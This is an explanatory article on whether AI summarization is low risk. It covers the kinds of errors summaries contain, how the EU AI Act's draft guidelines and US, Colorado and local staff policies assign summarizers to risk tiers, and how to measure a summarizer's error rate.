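# Is AI summarization low risk? How summaries go wrong, and whether risk tiers based on the task predict harm

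## What AI summarization is, and why it is usually called low risk

AI summarization is the use of software to turn a text or recorded speech into a shorter text that keeps what matters to its reader. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) traces automatic systems back to the 1950s. Today large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produce most of the summaries. Office staff use them to condense reports and meetings, doctors use them to write up consultations, and search engines use them to show summaries above the results.

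Laws and workplace policies on AI often sort its uses by risk, and they tend to rank summarizing among the least risky. For instance, the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) lists summarizing meetings, documents and reports as a low-risk use, along with drafting internal emails. The reasoning is that summarizing something does not by itself involve making a decision about it. Whether that makes it safe depends on what the tool summarizes, what kinds of errors it makes, and how the reader uses the summary.

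### How a language model writes a summary

A language model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) gives judges in England and Wales roughly this explanation. To get a summary, the software splits the source into tokens and feeds them to the model with an instruction such as "summarize this in five sentences". The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text so far, and the model computes again.

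For each new token *sᵢ*, the model computes *p*(*sᵢ* | *D*, *s₁* … *sᵢ₋₁*; *θ*), where *D* is the source document, *s₁* … *sᵢ₋₁* are the tokens of the summary so far, and *θ* is the set of numbers fixed by training. Conditioning on *D* shifts the odds, usually strongly, towards words that fit the source. But *θ* also carries traces of everything else the model trained on, and no step compares the finished sentence with a passage in *D*. The model therefore uses the same procedure to produce a sentence whether or not it has a counterpart in the source.

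How much of a model's answer comes from outside the supplied text varies. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 up to 50 short statements from a Wikipedia article and asked them to use this information to tell about the topic. For most of the models, 70 to 75 percent of the statements in the English answers followed from the supplied text. For two "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, it was about 55 percent. All six models drew most on the first quarter of the text and least on the last. "Tell me about" is a looser request than "summarize", and stricter instructions raised the share that followed from the text, so a summarizing tool would probably add less. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found that GPT-5 still hallucinated in about 6 percent of its sentences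 when asked for a summary.

Abstractive summarization means writing a shorter text in new words. In extractive summarization, the older method, a program labels each sentence of the source 1 or 0 and copies those labeled 1, so it cannot invent a name or a figure within a sentence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, gives paraphrase as the reason abstractive summaries are more prone to false information.

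Extractive summaries, which copy text directly from the source, can also mislead. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people read 1,600 summaries from 16 extractive systems, and 30 percent of the summaries contained at least one misleading problem. One source article reported that an Indian army team planned to carry rubbish down from Mount Everest and, further on, that more than 200 climbers had died attempting the peak. The summary joined these passages so that the climbers seemed to have died cleaning up the rubbish. Those systems are old now, but the problem came from selecting which parts of the source to include, which every summary has to do.

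### Four faulty summaries of one paragraph

The basic terms are easiest to see in an invented case. An inspector's note on a care home reads:

> Medicines at Harbour Road were in order, and the home tested its fire alarm in February. Two of the nine residents I spoke to said night staff had sometimes taken over half an hour to answer a call bell. The manager expects a new rota, starting in April, to shorten the wait.

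Suppose that one statement in the note is untrue. Nobody tested the alarm in February; the inspector copied the date from another home's log.

| Fault | Summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: a statement that the source does not support | Medicines were in order and the home tested its fire alarm in February. Two of nine residents said night staff were sometimes slow to answer call bells, and the home has hired more night staff. | The note mentions a rota and no hiring. |
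| Omission: something the reader needed and the summary left out | Medicines were in order, the home tested its fire alarm in February, and a new rota starts in April. | The complaint about call bells has gone. |
| Distortion: a change of emphasis, certainty, scope or tone that misleads, even with nothing invented | Residents say night staff take over half an hour to answer call bells. A new rota will shorten the wait from April. | Two of nine have become "residents", "sometimes" has gone, and the manager's expectation reads as a fact. |
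| Faithful summary of a wrong source | Medicines were in order and the home tested its fire alarm in February. Two of nine residents said night staff had sometimes taken over half an hour to answer a call bell. The manager expects a new rota in April to help. | Every statement matches the note, and the alarm test never happened. |

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. The last summary in the table is faithful but not factual, and models readily repeat this sort of error from a source. When Tao and colleagues swapped names in the supplied text to make it false, the share of GPT-4o's answers that followed from that text fell only from 72 to 69 percent. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell from 76 to 65 percent.

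Conversely, a summary can add something true that the source doesn't state. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket. According to the summary, he won the Masters Tournament, which is correct, but only a reader who knows what the jacket means can tell. They classify such sentences separately from fabrications, and about 9 percent of the sentences fell into this class. With earlier models, a reader could assume that additions were wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported that over 90 percent of the "extrinsic" hallucinations it studied, those that add information from outside the source, were wrong.

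None of the four care-home summaries looks faulty on its own. A reader who has the note can easily find the invented hiring by looking up the claim, but will find the missing complaint only by reading the whole note, since nothing in the summary points to it. The note does not help with the fire alarm.

### Three jobs with one name

The care-home case is the simplest kind of summarizing. The user supplies one complete document and gets a shorter one back.

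Summarizing a recorded conversation is harder than summarizing a written document. Software first has to turn the speech into a transcript, and any dose or name it gets wrong becomes part of the text being summarized. The meaning is also spread across several speakers. If a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers "not since Tuesday", the answer makes sense only with the question. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) says dialogue is more complicated than news articles because of these links between utterances and the question of who refers to whom. Medical consultations are a prominent use, and *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) examines them.

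The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), a form that state bodies fill in before using such tools, suggests linking summaries of meeting minutes to the full transcript. It also suggests limiting how long recordings and transcripts are kept. Both suggestions are sensible, but once the recording and transcript are deleted, nobody can check the summary against what people said.

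In the third job the user supplies only a question. A chatbot often searches for pages, picks some and condenses them into an answer. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes summarization as a critical component of such systems. The chatbot can go wrong before it condenses anything, by picking an outdated page or one about a different person with the same name, and the user may never open the page. California's form addresses this by limiting live web retrieval to the state's ca.gov sites. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarizing large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for judges, but calls AI tools a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. A chatbot answering a legal question both finds information and summarizes it.

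### Risk, and what a tier goes by

The risk of a summarizing tool depends on the chance of an error, the severity of its consequences, and the number of people exposed. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk more briefly as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A reader may or may not notice an error before it causes harm.

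Errors in summaries can be frequent even when their average potential harm is low. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examines GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Of these summaries, 42 percent contained a hallucination and 47 percent left out something clinically relevant. The errors averaged 0.57 on a scale of potential harm that runs to 7, but that average gives little information about the three errors that scored 4, the mark for potential permanent harm, or higher.

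A rare error can happen regularly when many people are exposed to it. Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI summary to the referrals its caseworkers read. Illingworth (2026) reported in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the service handles 1,200 cases a month and that there is no published accuracy figure. At a hypothetical rate of one misleading summary in a hundred, caseworkers would be misled in twelve cases a month.

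A risk tier is a class of AI uses to which a rule attaches the same duties. The AI Act has four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk (Teichmann, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*). Rule-makers must decide how to assign uses to tiers, often before anyone has measured any errors. Task-based tiering assigns a use by its task, such as summarizing, ranking or translating, and not by its setting, which is whose documents the system works on and for what decision.

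Georgia and California treat summarization differently depending on the material and how the summary is used. The State of Georgia's *Mitigating the Risks of Generative AI* permits summarizing news and journal articles but prohibits summarizing sensitive government documents. California's form gives "summarization tools" as an example of low risk, but the rating rises to moderate if the output supports a decision and no expert has checked it against the original, and to high if the tool processes personal data.

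European law adds the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The idea comes from product safety law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that it is hard to apply to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which have no specific purpose. People may also use a tool for something other than its intended purpose, as when a social worker pastes a child's case file into a tool sold for meeting notes. The AI Act calls such a departure "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if ordinary human behaviour makes it predictable.

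### The case for calling it low risk

The best reason to put summarization in a low risk tier is that any reader can immediately check a summary against its source. Someone using a program to predict whether a borrower will default may have to wait months or years to check the prediction. Workplace rules rely on people being able to check AI's work. San Francisco tells its staff to use AI only on content they know well enough to spot errors, and California wants a subject expert to validate both the input and the output.

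Summarization is also called low risk because it leaves the decision to a person. The clearest example is the judges' guidance, which allows summarizing, advises against using AI for legal analysis, and states that "judges must always read the underlying documents". If a judge follows that rule, a bad summary wastes a few minutes. The argument is weaker where nobody enforces such a rule, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

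The risk also depends on what would happen without the tool. A caseworker with one hour to read 300 pages will skim, and will miss things too. Many reports go unread. A colleague who writes the summary instead may be tired, or on the fortieth file of the week. A fair test compares the tool with that colleague, and the tool can be wrong fairly often and still do better.

In one recent study, people usually ranked human summaries above those written by AI models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people rate human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which was which. The raters ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 percent of pairings. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude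 Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. However, the human texts were reference summaries, which researchers treat as the standard. For most documents, the realistic alternative to a model is a hurried human summary, which the model may well beat.

The last reason is that summarization saves time. San Francisco asserts that these uses improve efficiency and reduce workload. It gives no measurement, but the saving is easy to believe, because a long report takes hours to read and its summary takes minutes. A high risk tier would reduce that saving. If a tool that summarizes parking committee minutes carried the same duties as one that screens job applicants, many offices would stop using it, and inspectors would have less time to check the screening tool.

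Checking a summary uses up the time it was meant to save. Someone who reads a 60-page report in full to verify a one-page summary has saved nothing. The practical answer is to look up only the claims that matter, which takes minutes and would catch the invented hiring at Harbour Road or the manager's expectation that was reported as fact. It would not reveal the complaint about the call bells, which the summary left out.

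## How the rules sort AI uses, and where summaries land

The EU's AI Act has no entry for summarizing. To classify a system, its provider (the company or public body that develops it and puts it on the market or into service) first considers the area in which people will use it and its purpose there. The task matters only later, when the provider looks for an exemption. Classification therefore starts from a different area and purpose for a summary of an asylum interview than for a summary of a lecture, even if the same model writes both.

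The fullest guide to this sorting is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment on 19 May 2026. It includes at least five examples of summarizing tools, which do not all fall in the same tier. The Commission acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, still expects regulators to start from them. A provider who classifies a tool differently would need to justify that in writing.

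### Area and use come first

Of the Act's four levels of risk, the high-risk level causes most of the difficulty for summaries. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as typical high-risk uses. Article 6 of the Act leads into this level by two routes. Product safety law supplies one of them, for AI in products such as medical devices. Most office and government summarizers have to worry about the other, Annex III, which lists eight areas:

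- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III names particular uses within each area, so working in the area is not enough to make a system high-risk. The list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. For education, it names deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour. A tool that summarizes lectures for students matches none of these. A tool that summarized the inspector's note on Harbour Road probably wouldn't match any listed use either, since Annex III does not mention inspecting care homes, even though a summary that left out the complaint about call bells could leave residents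 waiting at night.

Other entries in Annex III are broad. The entry on migration covers systems that assist authorities in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. The European Commission reads "assist" to include steps well before the decision, such as analysing what an applicant said at interview. The entry on courts covers systems that assist a judicial authority either in researching and interpreting facts and law or in applying the law to the facts, even if they don't recommend a decision.

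The classification can also depend on who uses the tool. Suppose a provider sells one summarizer in separate versions for judges, court-appointed experts and the parties' lawyers. The judges' version can fall within Annex III, and so can the experts' version if the experts work within the court's mandate and under its control. The lawyers' version stays outside, because a party's lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. All three could make the same mistake about the same witness statement. The distinction makes some sense, since a mistake arguably matters most when the reader is a judge, but it is based on the reader's office rather than the software.

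The credit entry covers evaluating the creditworthiness of people but not of companies. A summary of a company's accounts for a loan officer therefore falls outside the entry, as long as the provider does not intend the tool to assess anyone's personal finances.

High-risk systems are allowed, subject to duties that include performing accurately and as intended, assessing and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and providing for human oversight.

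### Whose purpose counts

The provider must define a system's intended purpose before putting the system on the market. A summarizer therefore has its tier before any caseworker reads its summaries, and possibly before anyone has counted its errors on real files.

This works well enough for a product with one job. Office summarizers are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost any use. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. Read literally, the proposal would put many general chatbots in the high-risk tier, however customers use them.

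Providers can avoid that by writing clear exclusions into all their materials, and most probably will. Responsibility then moves to the customer. For example, a ministry that sets up a meeting-notes tool to brief caseworkers on asylum claims changes the tool's intended purpose. If the result is a high-risk system, the ministry can take on the provider's obligations. But an employee who pastes a case file into the tool against the instructions is only misusing it, and the tool's risk tier doesn't change.

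Where Annex III refers to public authorities, it also covers private firms that act on their behalf. A contractor that summarizes visa files for a ministry therefore cannot treat its software as ordinary office equipment just because the contractor is a private company.

A provider also cannot lower the tier by promising that a person will make the decision. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which it works, so it "has no effect on the classification". The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider can hardly use that oversight as a reason to avoid the Act's other requirements.

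That rules out, at least under Annex III, the most common argument for calling summaries low risk, which is that a summary decides nothing by itself. Paragraph 71 allows a narrower version of the argument, in which the human's role may help show that the system's own task is only procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished work. But adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough on its own.

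### The filter, where the task counts

The Article 6(3) filter lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk tier even if Annex III covers it. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, all of which concern the system's task.

A narrow procedural task changes the form or arrangement of information without judging it. The European Commission would exempt a visa office's tool that scans documents, turns them into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, but not one that hides documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful". Summarizing fits this condition badly because a model that reduces 40 pages to one has to choose what to keep, and the reader sees the result of that choice without a label.

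An AI system improves the result of a completed human activity when it refines work a person has already finished, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision without adding reasoning or changing the outcome. This might cover a tool that shortens an official's finished decision for an internal register, but it would not cover one that summarizes the evidence before the official decides.

The condition on decision-making patterns covers checks on past decisions, such as finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and has little to do with summaries. Most summaries will depend on the condition for preparatory tasks.

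A preparatory task comes before the assessment itself. The Act's recitals give indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples. They require the output's possible impact on the later assessment to be "very low", and paragraph 105 of the draft repeats this. Under paragraph 108, output that informs an official counts as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information. The European Commission's example is a system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, which qualifies because it does not analyse or evaluate the particular case. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify for the exemption.

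On those two paragraphs alone, a summary of an applicant's interview looks doubtful, because it concerns a particular case and the caseworker reads it to assess that case. A provider could reply that condensing an interview is processing, which the recitals expressly allow, and that a summary contains no recommendation. Both readings are reasonable, but the draft's examples favour the provider's.

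Paragraph 88 matters most to anyone who expects a risk tier to reflect measured risk. Once a system meets a condition, the European Commission writes, "there is no separate or independent assessment" of whether it poses a significant risk. The Commission accepts that certain risks might remain. In the same paragraph, it tells providers to read the conditions narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

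Under the test, harm therefore matters through the tool's influence on the outcome. How often a summarizer makes errors, how severe they are and how many people are exposed to them don't directly count. Models with errors in one sentence in five and one in five hundred could both qualify as preparatory. A bad summary does influence the outcome if, for instance, it omits an applicant's account of being tortured and the caseworker relies on it without reading the interview. But the provider classifies the tool before it goes into service, when nobody knows how caseworkers will use it.

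A system exempted by the filter does not have to meet the high-risk tier's requirements, including those meant to ensure that it performs accurately. The rules therefore give a provider that classifies its summarizer as preparatory less reason to find out how often the summarizer is wrong.

### When the exemption fails

A system that profiles people can never use the filter. Processing counts as profiling if it is automated, uses personal data, and aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, behaviour, reliability or performance at work. An AI summary of a person's file always meets the first two conditions, so whether it counts depends on what the tool is for. An evaluation has to involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. A tool that condenses a job interview into a page would therefore not obviously be profiling, but it probably would be if it produced a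 paragraph on how dependable the candidate seems, and that change might take only one line in the instruction the software sends to the model.

Providers also cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Under paragraph 75, if several components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the provider must classify them as one system. The European Commission gives the example of a tool for courts with many similar claims. The tool extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups similar cases, then searches for earlier decisions and suggests text for the ruling. Extracting and grouping the facts would be preparatory if the tool did nothing else, but it is high-risk as part of the whole tool.

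This may be the most important part of the draft for summarizers, since few vendors now sell one alone. A typical product for caseworkers might summarize the interview, flag contradictions with earlier statements and propose questions. The draft treats flagging contradictions in an asylum claim as material influence, so an assistant that did all three jobs would be high-risk, and its summaries could not be exempted separately. The same summarizer could be exempt as a stand-alone product, even if it produced identical text, provided it was genuinely separate and did not feed the other functions.

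Besides preventing evasion, the rule makes sense because a caseworker who sees a summary next to a warning about contradictions will read the summary differently. An error in the summary could also cause a false warning, which would then appear to confirm the error.

### Who checks the classification

The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why Annex III covers the system, identify the condition that exempts it, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The assessment does not have to include an error rate or a test on real documents.

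The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept registration but shortened the form. Its recitals describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and the shorter form as more proportionate. The regulation deleted two items from the form, including the provider's short summary of its grounds for claiming the exemption. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

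Outsiders can find out even less in asylum cases. The Act's registration provision, which Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* reproduces as it stood before the July amendments, puts entries for migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. An asylum lawyer could not use the database to check whether an exemption had been claimed for a ministry's summarizer. Secrecy may be justified for tools that detect smuggling or forged documents, but the reason for it is less clear when a tool summarizes applicants' statements.

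Regulators can correct a provider's mistake by evaluating the classification themselves and ordering the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified a system to get around those rules. But they would need some reason to look, and a sentence missing from a summary seldom gives them one, because the applicant and the caseworker may both not know it is missing.

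### Five summaries in the Commission's draft

The draft's own examples show how these tests work together. The table sets out five that involve summaries.

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews for the file | Annex III covers it, but it is exempt as preparatory | It does not advise on next steps or suggest an outcome |
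| Summarizes or selects the key arguments from the transcript of a court hearing | Possibly high-risk | It goes beyond technical recording |
| Identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarizes the text for a judge | Likely high-risk | It gives meaning to the sources or draws legal conclusions from them |
| Summarizes published decisions and search results in a public case-law database | Annex III covers it, but it is exempt as a narrow procedural task | It helps users search and consult case law |
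| Turns judgments into accessible summaries for the press and public | Outside Annex III | It does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases |

Most of these risk ratings depend on how closely the summary is tied to a pending case. A judgment is finished before anyone summarizes it for the press, so an error in the summary might embarrass the court but wouldn't change the result. A published decision in a database comes from another case, and a judge who wants to rely on it can read the decision itself. Tools that summarize arguments or legal issues in a case still before the court are rated higher risk.

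The asylum summary does not fit this pattern. It concerns a pending case, and the European Commission explains that Annex III includes asylum tools because errors can cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm to vulnerable people. Yet a summary of what an applicant told an official is exempt, while a summary of what the parties argued in a civil hearing may be high-risk. Shortening an interview requires judging what is important in it, although the Commission might argue that a neutral summary takes no judgement, whereas picking out "key arguments" does.

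Much depends on the word "neutral", which the draft does not define in this example. Its other asylum examples suggest a demanding standard. A tool that organizes a case file is exempt if it neither ranks nor omits any material. A tool that extracts location data from an applicant's phone is exempt if it presents all the data without prioritizing any. A tool that highlights differences between two statements must do so word for word. In all three, neutrality means leaving nothing out. A summary has to leave things out, so the word must mean something weaker here, perhaps only that the summary takes no side.

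The draft does list functions that disqualify an asylum summarizer from the exemption, including assessing the applicant's credibility and linking the applicant's statements to the legal framework. The rule on legal links could apply to an ordinary feature. Caseworkers would find it convenient to have the interview arranged under headings such as "fear of persecution" and "protection by the state", which are legal criteria for refugee status. A summary with those headings links the applicant's words to the law, so the tool would probably become high-risk.

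The list also includes "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements", which is close to a definition of hallucination. If this phrase describes what the tool actually does, hardly any language model could qualify, since even GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6 percent of its summary sentences in the test by Ding and colleagues. If it describes what the provider intends the tool to do, a provider meets the requirement by designing the tool to stick to the source, even if it sometimes hallucinates by accident. The second reading fits better with an Act that classifies by intended purpose. Under that reading, the one phrase in the example that seems to refer to accuracy would not require the tool to be accurate.

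The list does not include omission. A summary that leaves out the applicant's most important reason for fleeing still counts as neutral under the example's wording, because it adds nothing to the statements, contains no comment on credibility and makes no legal link.

Two more court examples show that the draft classifies tools by function. It places a tool that reconstructs a timeline of events from case evidence outside the high-risk category, because the tool organizes the material without evaluating it. But the tool must choose which events to include and which date to use when two documents give different dates, and a judge may find a timeline more persuasive than a summary paragraph. Speech-to-text software for hearings is also outside the category. The European Commission acknowledges that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights, but holds that this does not by itself make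 the software high-risk.

This is a defensible way to write a product law. Providers need to know their duties before they sell a product, and they can describe a tool's function at launch, while its effects on asylum decisions may take years to study. The drawback is that people can learn from a summarizer's tier what kind of work its provider built it for, but very little about how well it does that work.

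### Dates, and what could still change

The Commission was supposed to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to the law firm Arendt's calendar, consultation on the drafts ran from 19 May to 23 July. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission's page for the guidelines has three drafts and no final text. The summary examples could therefore still change, and a provider who relies on the word "neutral" should check the adopted version.

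The duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still under development.

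The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market or in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that installs a high-risk summarizer in the autumn of 2027 and leaves its design alone could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. An important question is whether regulators will treat a new underlying language model as a significant design change, because vendors replace their models often and a new model can make different mistakes.

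### Other schemes, other tests

US federal agencies classify AI uses by how much the output influences consequential decisions. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards.

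Under this test, a summary's tier depends partly on how the reader uses it. If a benefits officer reads each claim and uses the AI summary as a reminder, the summary is hardly a principal basis for the decision. If the officer gradually stops opening the claims, the summary may become the only basis, even though the software hasn't changed. To notice that the tool had moved up a tier, an agency would have to observe its staff. That is more work than reading the vendor's documentation, but the documentation doesn't show how staff use the summaries.

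The American threshold is also higher than the European one for summaries that materially influence a decision without being its principal basis, for example by determining which of six grounds for appeal the officer looks at first. Read strictly, the EU filter would not exempt such a summary. The American definition would probably not cover it unless the agency's use was on the list of presumed high-impact purposes.

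Colorado's AI act of 2024 used a threshold between the two. In its original text, a system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as employment, housing, lending or health care. A substantial factor had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. The text exempted narrow procedural tasks in almost the same words as the EU filter, but did not exempt preparatory ones. A tool that summarized rental applications for a landlord would probably have counted as high-risk, because a summary that omits a good reference can alter the outcome. Legislators reopened the act in 2025 to postpone it, so anyone classifying a tool in Colorado will need the current wording.

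The guidance for judges in England and Wales sorts uses by task, accepting summaries but not legal analysis. It creates no tiers with legal duties attached. Judges there may regard summarizing a long bundle of documents as one of the better uses of AI, but under the Commission's draft, a tool that picks out the legal issues and summarizes them for an EU judge is likely to be high-risk.

The two approaches are closer than they appear. The English guidance is lenient about summaries largely because it requires judges to read the underlying documents. Under the Commission's draft, such a rule does not help a provider keep its tool out of Annex III. Both approaches also separate summarizing from legal analysis, which is difficult when a summary does some of each. For example, leaving a clause out of a summary of a contract dispute is in effect a judgment about whether the clause matters.

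Staff policies have to be simpler, because an employee who needs to summarize a report quickly will not work through four conditions and a rule on combined systems. The policies of California, Georgia and San Francisco rely mostly on things an employee can see at once, such as the task and the kind of document.

Suppose an official wants a one-page summary of a person's disability benefit claim before deciding whether to grant it. The rules would treat this use differently, even though the summary and its possible errors are the same. San Francisco's list would rate it low-risk based on the task alone. California's form would rate it high because of the personal data, and Georgia would probably forbid it. Under the US federal test, the rating would depend on whether the official also read the claim. In the EU, the tool would fall under the Annex III entry on eligibility for public benefits,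 and its tier would depend on whether the provider could call the summary preparatory.

| Scheme | Test applied | Tier for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 | Area and intended purpose first, then the task, through the Article 6(3) filter | Outside Annex III for most office uses; in listed uses, exempt if procedural or preparatory, otherwise high-risk |
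| US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Whether the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, plus a list of presumed high-impact purposes | Usually not high-impact if staff also read the source; high-impact if they decide important matters mainly from the summary |
| Colorado's AI act, original 2024 text | Whether the system makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | High-risk if the summary assists in such a decision and could alter it, unless the task is narrow and procedural |
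| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Task | No formal tier; potentially useful, provided the judge reads the documents |
| San Francisco staff guidelines | Task | Low for meetings, documents and reports |
| California risk assessment form | Task, then data and use | Low by default; moderate if it supports a decision and no expert has checked it; high with personal data |
| Georgia staff guidance | Sensitivity of the material | Permitted for news and journal articles; prohibited for sensitive government documents |

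## How to measure a summarizer's errors

Most of these schemes let an organization put a summarizer in a tier without knowing how often it is wrong. Measuring the error rate is laborious but not complicated. People compare a sample of summaries with their sources, claim by claim, and count the errors. Software can do part of the comparison, but it also makes errors, and someone has to measure those too.

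### Checking by hand

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of the documents the tool will actually work on, and summarize them with the settings that staff will use.
2. Split each summary into single claims, so that a sentence with two facts in it becomes two claims.
3. Label each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or absent from it.
4. List the facts in the source that the reader needed, and mark the ones missing from the summary. It helps to write the list before reading the summary, which could otherwise influence what seems important.
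5. Grade each error and omission by what could happen if the reader relied on the summary.

The Harbour Road summary with the invented hiring of night staff makes four claims. The inspector's note supports three of them: medicines were in order, the home tested its fire alarm in February, and two of nine residents said night staff were sometimes slow to answer call bells. The note doesn't mention the hiring. If the reader needed five facts (the state of the medicines, the alarm test, the complaint, the length of the wait and the new rota), the summary contains only the first three.

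Precision is the share of a summary's claims that are supported, here 3/4. Recall is the share of needed facts that the summary includes, here 3/5. The Harbour Road summary that left out the complaint makes three claims, all supported, and includes three of the five needed facts. It has perfect precision and the same recall, so it looks like the better summary, although it omits the most important thing in the note. Only the severity grades would show how serious that omission is. Both summaries also get credit for the alarm test that never happened, because the procedure measures faithfulness to the note, not factuality.

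A good score on precision does not imply a good one on recall. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) compared automatic measures of the two and found that measures of one did not capture the other. Models can also gain on one at the expense of the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65 percent of its answers, compared with 57 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, but scored 60 percent on covering the essential facts, compared with Gemini's 68 percent. A buyer who measured only one could choose the wrong model for the job.

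Splitting summaries into claims matters because people who judge a whole summary at once tend to forgive a single error. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five language models labeled each sentence separately, and the researchers checked whether the human labels followed the worst sentence or the average. The human labels followed the average more closely with all five models in two collections, and with three of the five in the other two.

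In the worst collection, 40 percent of the summaries that people had labeled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator checked 28 of these sentences against the sources and found 22 unfaithful. In the other three collections, the share of such summaries was between 2 and 14 percent. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to judge, since Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported claims inside sentences that people had approved.

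Some claims remain hard to label. FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries by ten models, has a "benign" label for additions that the article does not state but general knowledge supports, such as Jack Nicklaus's Masters win, and a "questionable" label for unclear cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84 of the summaries were benign and 67 questionable. FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary documents should produce fewer unclear cases. But an organization still has to decide in advance whether a benign addition counts as an error, because this can change the error rate considerably.

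At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the share of items they agree on and *pₑ* is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *LongNovel* (2026), a test built on summaries of novels, reports values from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for errors about numbers. A low kappa in an organization's own check usually means the labeling instructions are unclear, and it is better to fix them before labeling the rest of the summaries.

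A count of serious errors is a more useful measure of severity than a mean grade, which can hide them, as it did for the emergency department summaries. The people who check the AI summaries should also check some written by staff for comparison, without knowing which are which.

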